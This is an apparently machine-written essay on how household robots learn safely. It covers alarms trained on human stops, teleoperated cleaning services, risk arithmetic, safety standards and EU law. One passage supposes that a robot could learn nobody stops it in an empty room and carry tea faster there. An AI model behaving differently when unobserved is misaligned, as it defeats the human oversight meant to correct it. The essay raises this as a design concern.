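Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with the four obstacles. They tried the most obvious improvement, which is to forbid the drone from entering any state that would set off the alarm. This cut collisions from 52% of flights to 32%. The drone avoided the places where it had crashed before but hit the corners of the obstacles instead. The alarm could not warn of these crashes because the drone now avoided every state that the alarm covered.

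Their own method left the original controller in charge until its planned path entered the alarm region. A backup mode then steered the drone towards the nearest recorded safe flight and returned control once the danger had passed. Until the alarm sounded, the drone behaved as it had in the recordings, so the alarm stayed reliable. Collisions fell to 14%. A learned safety critic similar to the one in Recovery RL reduced them only to 50%, probably because 25 unsafe examples were too few to train it.

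The researchers then tried the backup mode on a real drone. One of them watched 100 simulated flights and flagged 52 as unsafe, for example for flying under a table, too close above it or through a ladder. They set the allowed miss rate at 9.6% to aim for about 5% unsafe flights (9.6% of 52%), though they couldn't guarantee this because the backup can fail too. In 30 real flights, the drone flew higher above the table and stayed out of the ladder. Some flights briefly entered the alarm region, which the simulated ones did not, perhaps because the real drone moved slightly differently.

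New kinds of hazard weaken the guarantee in the same way. When the recordings included no crashes on one side of the room, the alarm missed more crashes the more often the drone started on that side. When a quarter of the recorded crashes came from that side, the miss rate stayed close to its 5% limit. A robot therefore needs some examples of each kind of danger, but their proportions matter less.

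For a household robot, suppose 99 stops have limited the miss rate to 1%. The family then gets a dog, and a tenth of all unsafe events now involve the dog. If the alarm recognises none of these, the overall miss rate could be:

10% + (90% × 1%) = 10.9%

The robot could collect new stops that involve the dog. But if the alarm already prevents most of the old dangers, the person will make few new stops, mainly in situations the alarm misses.

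### A person with a remote control

In an earlier study, *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a small wheeled robot learned from being stopped on real pavements. A person followed it with a remote control and took over when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to, then put it back on the pavement. This happened 1,926 times over 17.4 kilometres and six hours, or about once every 9 metres. Some takeovers came after a collision, so the data include both near misses and real failures.

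A neural network learned from the recordings to predict which steering commands would lead to a takeover. The robot then chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk. On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, it averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers, compared with 13.4 metres for a robot that only imitated good driving. On another stretch, the average rose from 101 to 218 metres after the robot trained on its first run there.

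The imitating robot did worse partly because it could not learn from the takeovers. A takeover shows the robot what to avoid but not what to do instead, so it matters how training uses it. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* tested this with simulated collisions. A robot trained only on successful runs collided in 12.3% of tests. Mixing collisions directly into the training data raised the rate to 14.8%. The rate was lowest, at 10.9%, when collisions were used only to teach the robot which situations were bad and it still copied its actions from successful runs.

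Constant supervision does not prevent every collision either. In *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021), supervisors watched a walking robot throughout a 3.2-kilometre test and could take over at any time. The robot still hit two of 19 obstacles, a bin and a narrow pole. Both collisions were minor, and nobody needed to intervene.

### Labels from brakes, bumpers and lasers

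A robot can also get warnings from an automatic brake instead of a person. *SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes an Apple robot that learned in a real office with automatic emergency braking. The brake stopped the robot when its sensors showed an obstacle on its predicted path and it would soon be too late to avoid a collision. The robot lost points for each stop, so it learned to steer away earlier. To produce enough stops, a human driver drove the robot along set routes and sometimes deliberately tried to crash it.

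In a later one-hour test with a human driver, the robot had 14 collisions with no safety system, four with the brake alone and one with SAFER. Emergency stops fell from 27 with the brake alone to three with SAFER. Srouji and colleagues aimed to minimize crashes in training, not eliminate them. Some probably did happen in training, since the robot had four collisions in an hour with the brake alone.

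Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, might recognise a wider range of dangers than a brake can. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 34,912 images from recordings of three mobile robots. Each image was labelled "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe" using distance measurements and, for one robot, a bumper. An image counted as unsafe if the robot touched something or came closer than a limit between 35 and 60 centimetres, depending on the robot. Only 4.06% of the images were unsafe, and some of these showed real contact.

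The models almost never recognised an unsafe image. Farooq and colleagues tried 96 combinations of model, number of recent images and extra sensor data, and none identified more than 1.06% of the 1,419 unsafe images, or about 15. The most accurate combination classified 73.4% of all images correctly, compared with 71.6% for a program that always answered "safe".

The models did better at warning in advance. Farooq and colleagues counted the answer "potentially unsafe" as a warning and compared the timing of these warnings with that of 86 unsafe events. They considered a warning useful if it came early enough for the robot to react and brake, but no more than five seconds earlier than necessary.

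| Model and input | Useful | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images with motion and laser data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

InternVL with six images gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but it also warned far too often. It classified only 54.3% of all images correctly, so it must have raised false alarms on at least about 24% of the safe ones, even if it got every potentially unsafe and unsafe image wrong. A robot that slowed down at each warning would be needlessly slow.

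Farooq and colleagues suggest that motion blur or a blocked view may make the moment of contact itself hard to recognise. The models were not trained on these recordings and were much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so stronger ones may do better. Because the test used recordings, it does not show what would happen if a robot acted on the warnings. As with the drone, the robot's reactions could lead to situations unlike those in the data.

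The labels also limit which dangers such a test can find. A robot carrying a knife past a child two metres away would count as safe, and so would one pouring bleach into the wrong bottle.

### What a person misses, and what only a person can point out

A person can object to hazards such as a knife or bleach, but reacts much more slowly than SAFER's braking check, which took 8 milliseconds. If someone needs a second to notice a danger and press a button, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres before the button is pressed. Feldman and colleagues suggest that users can correct for this afterwards by marking a state from a few moments before the failure. This makes the next alarm sound earlier, but it does not prevent the first collision.

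Hazards that nobody notices are harder to correct. The guarantee limits how often the alarm stays silent when the person would have stopped the robot, not how often someone gets hurt. If a parent doesn't notice that the robot keeps leaving pan handles within a child's reach, those trips are recorded as safe. The version of the alarm that uses safe trips then becomes less likely to sound the next time.

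Needless stops cause the opposite problem. Someone who is nervous around the robot may stop it whenever it enters the room, and the alarm will learn to do the same. Feldman and colleagues propose checking whether an alarm based on one person's stops also predicts another person's. If it does not, the robot can keep separate alarms and stop when either one goes off. In a home with one nervous and one relaxed resident, the nervous resident's alarm would then cause most of the stops. That may be right if the nervous resident is more likely to get hurt.

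Kahn and colleagues call constant monitoring "tedious and costly". It probably also gets harder as the robot improves, because a supervisor who steps in every 200 metres has much more time to lose focus than one who steps in every 9 metres. Remote operators in commercial service, whom the next section describes, may face the same problem. Kahn and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for supervision only when it is uncertain, but it may not be uncertain about a danger it has never encountered.

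If a robot that learns to avoid stops can see the residents through its camera, it might also learn that nobody stops it when the room is empty, and carry the tea faster there. The designers could remove people from the stop predictor's data, but then the robot could not learn to be careful around children.

Despite these problems, stops can reveal what people object to, which no distance sensor measures. The researcher could flag flying under the table even if it did not end in a collision. In a home, a resident might stop the robot from opening a letter, entering a bedroom while somebody is asleep, or using a dead parent's mug, which a laser cannot identify as irreplaceable.

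However, a single stop doesn't show which part of the situation was wrong. When someone stops the robot as it lifts a mug, the reason might be the mug, the grip, the speed or the hot tea inside. An alarm that compares whole camera images might sound for every mug on the same shelf but miss the same mug in the sink. More stops would eventually narrow down the reason, but each one puts the mug at risk again, so it would be safer for the robot to put the mug down and ask what was wrong.

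## How robots in people's homes learn today

The drone researchers could stop a simulated flight too late without breaking anything. Companies are now sending robots into homes, where a mistake can break real dishes, and most of these companies give the robots little autonomy. A remote operator watches through the robot's cameras and steers it through whatever it can't do alone. The company then trains the robot on the recordings.

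Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, has sold cleaning visits by humanoid robots on these terms since late July 2026. The robots vacuum, scrub toilets and wipe kitchen counters. They cleaned more than 50 homes in about the first month, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). Frandino's Reuters story, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, describes the service as a bet that humanoids can cope with clutter that earlier machines could not. By November the company had done a couple of hundred cleanings, according to *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a reporter's test.

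### Who moves the robot

Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, says in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid on its own. A person therefore operates each robot with help from AI. Maxam reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026) that the operator decides when the robot may do a task alone and when to take over. To make a bed or fold laundry, the operator performs the movements, and sensors send them to the robot to copy.

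How much the robots do alone is unclear. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Koch says that the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and that people mostly direct this. A few months later Tau's cofounder, Cornelia Weinzierl, told MIT Technology Review that it could vacuum and mop without human help. The robot may have improved, or Weinzierl may have meant only the movements, not the choice of where to clean. Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that available reporting doesn't establish how often operators step in. A rival, Gatsby, says one of its humanoids cleaned a San Francisco home fully autonomously in May 2026, but like Weinzierl's claim, this comes from the company itself.

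NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is for people who want to keep a robot at home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In a Polish article from July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with operators steering it at first. A Russian article from late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), describes it as already on sale but run by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. NEO therefore has little or no record in customers' homes so far. When it launched, Fortune (2025) reported that an owner who wanted it to vacuum or clean the bathroom would have to let a 1X employee control its body and see through its cameras. In a Wall Street Journal test, NEO did none of the tasks autonomously.

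Both companies also forbid some tasks. 1X keeps NEO away from hot, heavy and sharp objects, and Tau's robots don't climb ladders, move heavy furniture or clean up biohazards. These bans rule out some of the worst possible trials, including any with a cup of hot tea. But a ban on hot objects works only if the robot or its operator can tell that an object is hot, and a kettle that has just boiled looks much the same as a cold one.

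### What goes back into training

Chatbots learned from existing text. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) explains that no comparable archive shows how hard to press on a mop or how best to grip a cup, so robotics companies have to collect the data themselves. Tau records video, depth measurements, the robot's own readings and every movement command from the operator. Koch says the robots will first learn to imitate people and later to outperform them.

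In the usual form of imitation learning, the recording pairs each camera image with the movement the operator made next. Training adjusts a neural network until the movements it predicts from the images are close to those the operators made. Given a new image of a cup, the network produces a movement that an operator might have made.

The network can learn to hold a cup this way without ever breaking one, but it doesn't learn where the danger starts. If operators always grip a glass with about 5 newtons, their recordings look the same whether the glass cracks at 6 newtons or at 60. This is the problem of the two kitchens again, except that a person now supplies the safe seed. The robot is fairly safe while it stays close to what operators do. If its fingers wear and it starts to squeeze harder, the recordings don't show how much force is too much.

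Touch sensors could turn an operator's slips into useful data. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, though the robot still needs reliable autonomy. If a cup slides a few millimetres before the operator tightens the grip, the sensors could measure that near miss. The company would have to find and label these moments, because otherwise the network may learn to let cups slide.

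Other companies collect household data with a person in the room. In Beijing, the household-services platform 58.com charges 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit from a human cleaner and a wheeled robot made by X Square. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) calls such services largely a data-gathering exercise for now. The human cleaner can hear a plate rattle and lift it out of the way, which a remote operator can't do. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (闫, 2026) reports that Hubei Giga World Robot, a Wuhan company, announced a free trial of 100 humanoids in ordinary households, due to begin in the third quarter of 2026.

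Superhuman AI's *Robotics special* reports that the start-up Shift offers free visits from a human cleaner who wears a camera to record footage for training robots. No robot is present, so none can break anything during the visit. But video does not record how hard the cleaner presses, and a skilled cleaner rarely makes the mistakes that a robot with claws will make.

### Practising on laundry and espresso

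A robot that only copies its operators is unlikely to become much better than they are. Physical Intelligence, another San Francisco company, therefore added reinforcement learning in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot first learns from demonstrations, then attempts the task itself. Expert operators take over when it goes wrong, and people mark whether each attempt succeeded.

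A second network learns from these attempts to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish. Suppose it predicts 40 seconds when the robot reaches for a sleeve and 30 seconds once the robot has hold of it. If the movement took 5 seconds, it counts as good because it cut the predicted time remaining by 10 seconds. The main network trains on both good and bad movements, each labeled as such, and is then instructed to produce good ones.

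The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

These robots learned from their own failures, but they did not explore freely. Their new behaviour came mainly from small random variations in what they already did and from operators' corrections. Most failures did only minor damage, such as crumpling a shirt or squashing a box, although an espresso machine can scald someone. Training scored the robots on speed and success at the task, with no separate score for safety, so breaking a vase would count against a robot only if someone marked the attempt as a failure.

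### What has gone wrong so far

The best-documented problems occurred when journalists tried the robots. On MIT Technology Review's first booking, the Tau robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The company waived the charge and sent a robot for a second visit, which went more smoothly, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

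Emily Kate Genatowski, who lived with a humanoid robot for a year, also reports broken crockery and difficulty getting insurance. Insurers need to know how often such robots cause damage, and there are hardly any figures. Neither Tau nor 1X appears to publish counts of breakages, injuries or operator takeovers.

Tau's first 200 cleanings, like the quadrotor's 30 flights, are too few to rule out serious accidents. Even if none of them injured anyone, the injury rate could still be as high as 1.5% of cleanings, at 95% confidence. Tau plans to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027, and a 1.5% injury rate would then mean about 15 people hurt each week. The true rate may be far lower, but nobody outside the company can check.

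It is also unclear who pays if the robot breaks something. The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) covers the company's terms on recording, deletion and refunds in some detail but doesn't mention breakages.

Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, worries more about robots hurting people than about them breaking things. He warned CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, and that one that falls may thrash about as it tries to get up and hit someone nearby. He would not want one anywhere near a child. Koch replies that operators watch to keep people and robots apart, and can switch a robot to a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. That may be a reasonable backup for a robot holding a cloth in an empty room, but lying down could itself be dangerous if the robot is carrying a full bucket past a toddler.

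### What a remote operator can and cannot do

An operator already knows about dangers that an engineer would have to write into a safety function for the safe-exploration methods. Most adults know, for example, not to mix bleach and limescale remover in a toilet bowl. The operator can also handle objects that the robot has never encountered.

However, no one knows how often safety violations occur under this protection, and it depends on equipment that can fail. GoSafe allows a trial that hasn't been proven safe only while a working backup is ready. When heat shut down the equipment in Tau's control room, the robot lost its operator in the middle of a job and stalled, which was harmless that time.

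Tau's operators also can't hear what happens in the home, because the company keeps the microphones off to protect residents' privacy. They can talk to residents, but a resident who shouts "stop" gets no response, and an operator won't hear a tap dripping or a glass starting to crack.

Residents can end the visit at any time, but they lose the $30 fee unless Tau decides to refund it. Losing the fee discourages people from stopping a visit, which is a problem if stops are supposed to teach a robot what people object to. A resident who is only slightly worried about a wobbling lamp may wait to see what happens, so the company misses an early warning.

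Residents give up some privacy to help robots learn to avoid errors. Tau's robots record the whole visit with cameras on the head and wrists, and the company does not blur faces. It keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion, and it can't remove what a trained model has already learned from it. Bedrooms and bathrooms are off limits unless the customer allows them. Tau says its price is low because of the recordings. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* cites an estimate by the head of the data company Micro1 that robotics firms spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data from specialist suppliers.

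The arrangement also needs a lot of labour. Tau usually sends two robots to a home, each with its own operator. A thousand one-hour cleanings a week would take 2,000 operator hours, or 50 people working 40 hours each, not counting breaks and training. 量子位's *“天线宝宝”机器人上门做保洁，200元/小时，纯·人工·智能* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch, reports that the company has fewer than ten people.

Tau therefore has a strong reason to let each operator supervise several robots as soon as the software allows. Operators would then spend more time watching and less time steering, and might react more slowly when a robot needs help. Koch expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029.

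### What the robot still can't learn about one home

Recordings from hundreds of homes can teach a robot what most kitchens have in common, but they are much less useful for learning what is unusual about a particular kitchen. According to 量子位, Tau says that after a few cleanings, the robot it sends on weekly visits remembers where a household's things belong. It is unclear whether the software stores this information, the operator remembers it, or someone writes it down. In any case, a robot can put a mug back on the right shelf every week without having any information that the mug is irreplaceable.

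Residents may also hide what the robot most needs to learn about. Before the visit described in MarketWatch, the reporter put away the mail and taped paper over personal photographs. Tau's customers can put a glass cabinet off limits. These precautions are sensible and prevent damage at the time, but they give the robot no practice near fragile or treasured objects, so it is no better prepared if someone later leaves the cabinet open.

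If operators keep residents at a distance, the recordings will contain few examples of a robot working safely beside a child. A robot that later works without an operator will then have the least data about the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

Some harm also happens after the robot has left. A dripping tap may overflow a blocked sink that evening, or someone may slip on a floor that the robot left wet. The recording ends with a clean kitchen, so the visit would count as a success in training unless the resident reports the harm and the company links the report to the right few seconds of video. A resident could prevent some of these harms by telling the company before the first visit about a slow drain or a grandmother who walks with a stick.

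## How much exploration risk a household should bear

A household might consist of two adults, a toddler and a grandparent who is staying for a month and walks with a stick. Their new robot still has to learn how to handle the family's cups, the kettle and the gate at the top of the stairs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues) starts from the premise that robots working among people can't avoid every accident, because they may misjudge their surroundings or a part may suddenly fail. Someone therefore has to decide which trials the robot may make in this home and who may be nearby during them.

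### Sorting the trials

*Failing Gracefully* offers a way to compare trials by defining the impact of a failure as the probability that it harms something, multiplied by the severity of the harm. Hot coffee gets a higher severity than iced water, even if both are equally likely to land on someone. The calculation pairs the robot's body, the object it carries and that object's contents with every person and thing nearby, then adds up the results. A robot that plans its route this way may carry a bottle of hot water on the side of the hallway farther from a person.

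This formula assumes that the robot has already failed, which suits a sudden breakdown. When a robot can choose whether to make a trial, the chance of failure matters too:

risk of a trial = chance that it fails × chance that the failure reaches someone × severity

Suppose a robot spills one time in 50 when it carries a full cup at a new speed, and one spill in five would hit the toddler if she were in the kitchen. With her there, one attempt in 250 would hit her. If the kitchen is empty, no spill can hit her, and the robot can still learn from just as many spills.

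Letting a robot experiment in an empty room protects people only if the danger ends with the trial. A grandparent can slip on a puddle the robot left ten minutes earlier, and a gate that looks latched but isn't may stay that way until a toddler leans on it. An adult should also confirm that the room is empty, because the robot's camera may not see a toddler behind the sofa.

| Trial | Worst plausible result | Can anyone undo it? | Who could suffer | Decision |
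|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a plastic cup of cold water over the sink | Wet worktop | Yes | Nobody | Explore |
| Carrying the same cup across the kitchen | Someone slips on the puddle | Not a broken hip | Anyone who walks in before the floor is dry | Explore only in an empty room, and keep people out until the floor is dry |
| Pouring cold water from the unplugged kettle | Puddle, dented kettle | Not a broken hip | Anyone who walks in before the floor is dry | Explore only in an empty room, as above |
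| Washing the adults' own mugs | Broken mug | Only if the mug is replaceable | The mug's owner | Ask first |
| Latching the stair gate while the toddler is out | The gate looks shut but isn't | Yes, if an adult notices | The toddler, later | Ask first, and have an adult check the latch after each trial |
| Pouring boiling water | Severe scald | No | Anyone within reach | Never explore |
| Using the stair gate while the toddler is upstairs | Fall down the stairs | No | The toddler | Never explore |

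Under a "never explore" rule, the robot may still pour boiling water with settings that the manufacturer has tested elsewhere, but it may not try new ones in the home. Even in an empty kitchen, trying new settings could hurt somebody who walked in. The robot can learn most of what it needs with cold water, which weighs and pours much the same, although it won't learn how steam fogs its camera.

The severity formula alone would not lead to these decisions. Suppose the family gives a broken mug a severity of 1 and a scalded toddler a severity of 10,000. A one-in-10 chance of breaking a mug then scores 0.1, the same as a one-in-100,000 chance of scalding the toddler. But the adults can replace most mugs, and nobody in the house can check the one-in-100,000 estimate. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the scald scores 10.

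The estimate of who gets hurt can also be wrong. The basic method in *Failing Gracefully* compares outlines seen from above. If half of the kettle's outline lies over the toddler, the method estimates the probability of harm as at least 50%, and if the outlines don't overlap, it estimates zero. Boiling water splashes well beyond the kettle's outline, so an engineer would have to draw a much larger outline for the water.

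Multiplying probability by severity is therefore useful for choosing between trials the family already accepts, such as two routes for carrying cold water, but it is a poor way to decide whether to put the toddler at risk at all.

### What a clean record proves

After a few months without an accident, the parents may feel that the robot has earned more freedom. A simple calculation shows how little such a record proves. If a trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when n × p is about 3. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that fits a clean record is therefore:

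highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statisticians' rule of three, a robot that has completed 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of one in 100. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or just over four years at 20 a day. By then, a toddler in the home will be at school and the family will probably have taken down the stair gate. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, or six and a half years.

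Whether a failure rate of one in 10,000 is low enough depends on whether it applies to each movement or each trial. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would still make one mistake a day. If the rate applies only to the 20 daily trials, the robot would fail once in about 500 days.

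The rule of three also assumes that every trial carries the same risk, which isn't true of a robot that is learning. Suppose it carries cups at 0.20 metres per second for 29,000 trials and at 0.44 for the next 1,000, all without a spill. Only the last 1,000 trials show much about the higher speed, and they are consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 330. Similarly, after a software update that changes how the robot moves, the earlier trials show little about its current failure rate.

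A company with many robots can collect evidence much faster. If 10,000 homes each contribute 20 trials a day, the fleet completes 30,000 trials in under four hours. But the result is an average across homes, and this family's risk may differ from it. Suppose 1% of homes have a type of gate that the robot fails to latch once in 200 tries, and the robot never fails with any other gate. The average failure rate is then one in 20,000, and the fleet has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. In a home with that type of gate, a robot that uses it 20 times a day would leave it unlatched about once every ten days.

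The company could reduce this problem by keeping a separate count for each type of gate, but each count would grow more slowly. It would also need someone to notice the failures, because a badly latched gate is less obvious than a broken cup and counts as a success unless somebody tests it.

### Delta in 10,000 homes

For a robot that uses a method like SafeOpt, delta is supposed to limit the risk before any safety record exists. With a delta of 0.05 per learning run, the guarantee allows violations in up to 500 of 10,000 homes. If each robot makes separate runs for cups, the kettle and the gate, the limit rises to 1,500 homes.

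Most violations of the 5-millimetre threshold for the tea would not spill it. But if the gate's safety function measures how far the bolt has gone in, a violation may let the toddler push the gate open.

A manufacturer has little reason to settle for 0.05, because a smaller delta costs the robot very little. Delta enters the formula for beta only through a logarithm. Leaving the other terms aside, and scaling the measurement errors to 1, its contribution is:

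√(2 × log(1/delta))

This term is about 2.4 for a delta of 0.05 and about 4.3 for a delta of 0.0001. Beta therefore rises by less than 2, while the number of homes in which the guarantee allows a violation falls from 500 to one. If the tea robot's model is uncertain by 1 millimetre, the robot needs less than 2 millimetres of extra margin. With the Lipschitz constant used earlier, this lowers its top speed by about 0.02 metres per second.

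The larger risk is that the assumptions are wrong:

chance of a violation ≤ delta + chance that the assumptions are wrong

Suppose 2% of 10,000 homes have something that doesn't fit the engineers' figures, such as a springy floor that makes the robot's arm shake. That could add violations in 200 homes, whatever delta is. Lowering delta from 0.05 to 0.0001 would cut the upper limit on homes with violations from 700 to 201, but lowering it further could cut the limit by at most one more home. The 2% is invented, and the real figure might be higher.

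Wrong assumptions can also affect many homes at once, for example if the Lipschitz constant is too low for a popular new mug. The company can limit the damage by releasing new software to a few homes first, preferably ones without small children. Once delta is small, the company will prevent more harm by testing mugs and floors than by reducing delta by another factor of ten.

### What the safety standards cover

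ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work near people outside factories. The published edition dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is a draft of its replacement, and the final version was in the approval phase by June 2026. A webinar advertisement from the testing firm Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to a 2026 edition, so publication is either close or very recent.

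The 2024 draft covers collisions, physical contact and "autonomous decisions and actions". The manufacturer decides how reliable a robot's protective systems must be by rating how severe a possible harm is, how likely it is and whether a person could avoid it. The last rating matters in this home because a toddler may reach for a tilting kettle that an adult might step away from.

No clause heading in ISO's draft mentions learning. The clause on autonomous decisions presumably applies when a robot chooses its next trial, but that is far from a limit on how many unproven trials it may make in someone's kitchen. The draft also defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits, which gives the household no say.

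The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety", so it does little to protect the family's mugs. A footnote warns manufacturers to consider whether the figures in some related standards, such as how fast people's limbs approach a machine, suit elderly people and children. The available figures are therefore least reliable for the toddler and the grandparent.

Limits on contact force come mainly from factories. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, set maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. According to The Robot Report, the latest edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, incorporates this specification. ISO published that edition in February 2025, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. It became a harmonised standard in the EU on 7 September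 2026, so manufacturers who follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements.

Those limits are for adults at work and may not be safe for a toddler's head. They also don't cover most of what could go wrong in this home. Boiling water can scald someone even if the robot applies no force, and an unlatched gate can lead to an injury while the robot is in another room.

### What EU law will require from January 2027

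EU law deals with learning more directly. The EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the old rules apply only to machines placed on the market before that date. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked for a delay to some requirements, including those on self-evolving behaviour, but in August 2026 EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

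In the Regulation, a safety function is something a machine does to protect people, such as stopping, not a measured distance from harm. The manufacturer must set the limits of these functions in a risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase".

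Further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. They must stay within their defined task and movement space. Their software must record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also clearly tell its operators what it will do and why, which would help a family decide whether to approve a trial.

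The Regulation therefore permits a robot to learn after sale but forbids changes that could create a hazard. How this applies to safe exploration is debatable. SafeOpt's fixed safety threshold counts in its favour, but its safe set grows as it learns, and its guarantee allows a small probability, delta, that one of the new settings is unsafe. The Regulation doesn't specify an acceptable probability, so a strict assessor might reject any delta above zero, while a lenient one might accept 0.05. S.S. Explorer's rule for lowering beta when it gets stuck would be harder to defend, because it lets the robot relax its own safety check.

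An even stricter requirement is that manufacturers pay particular attention to ensuring that no piece held by a machine falls. Read literally, this rules out a robot that learns to grip by dropping cups, even if the owner has agreed to lose them.

The Regulation may not cover this family's robot. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, which come under EU rules on electrical equipment, and similar products with Wi-Fi, which come under the rules on radio equipment. Its example is a washing machine. A humanoid that a family buys for housework might also count as a household appliance. However, ISO's draft includes an annex that relates its clauses to the Regulation, so the drafting committee evidently expects the Regulation to cover at least some service robots.

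The meaning of "self-evolving" is also disputed. Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers any system trained by machine learning, even if it stops learning before sale, because training is itself a form of evolution. The definition affects which robots need an outside assessment. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* places safety systems with self-evolving behaviour in Part A, the Regulation's higher-risk category. For this category, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) lists procedures such as an EU type-examination, in which an independent body examines the design.

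An examiner can't check what a robot will learn next year from this family's gate. The Regulation partly allows for this, because the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover the risks from any intended change in the robot's behaviour. The examiner could then check the limits on what the robot may learn. That works if the limits are simple, such as a maximum speed, but is much harder if they depend on a kernel that somebody guessed.

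The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation also clarifies that AI software performs a safety function only if its intended purpose, as defined by its provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify. A program that finds the fastest safe speed for carrying tea both reduces risk and improves performance, so its legal status may depend on how its provider describes it.

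*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. None of the rules described here specifies how much exploration the parents should accept.

### Who may accept a risk for whom

One answer is that the robot must not add any risk for people who haven't agreed to it. A toddler in the household can't agree, and a grandparent who lives there probably hasn't been asked. Parents do accept some risks on a child's behalf, such as those of a climbing frame, but usually because the child benefits, and a toddler gains nothing when a robot learns to make tea faster.

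This principle makes more sense as a limit on exploration than it does taken literally. The robot should try nothing new while a failure could hurt someone who hasn't agreed to the risk. A literal reading would ban the robot from the house, because even a robot that has stopped learning might fall on someone. The principle allows much more risk to cups. An owner may let the robot break all her own mugs, but if another adult's mug is in the same cupboard, she can't agree to the risk on his behalf.

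British safety law is more flexible and requires risks to be made as low as reasonably practicable. People must take every precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The Machinery Regulation uses similar wording when it requires designers to reduce noise to the lowest level, taking account of technical progress.

Most precautions in this home take little effort. The robot can wait until the toddler is at nursery, use cold water before hot, and practise on plastic before it touches china. The result is then almost the same as under the stricter principle. The two principles differ when precautions are burdensome. If the toddler is at home all day, the robot may never have an empty kitchen, and "reasonably practicable" might allow a few trials with cold water while she sits in a playpen across the room. The outcome depends heavily on who assesses the burden.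 A company might count the data it loses by waiting, but the parents have no reason to.

Another approach is to compare the robot with a human helper. Parents don't ask a babysitter to prove a spill rate below one in 10,000, and tired parents carry hot tea past toddlers every day. If the robot takes over that job and spills less often, the toddler is safer, even though the robot sometimes makes mistakes. This is a good argument against demanding zero risk, which would keep the robot out of the kitchen and leave the toddler exposed to her parents' spills.

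A family can check at home whether a robot breaks cups no more often than a careful helper. If the helper breaks one cup in 500, the robot could show that it is at least as good with 1,500 trials without a breakage, which would take 75 days at 20 a day. Scalds are far too rare to check this way, so only a fleet of robots could collect enough evidence. If a parent with a kettle scalded a child once in 100,000 uses, a single robot would need 300,000 trials without a scald, which would take about 41 years at the same rate.

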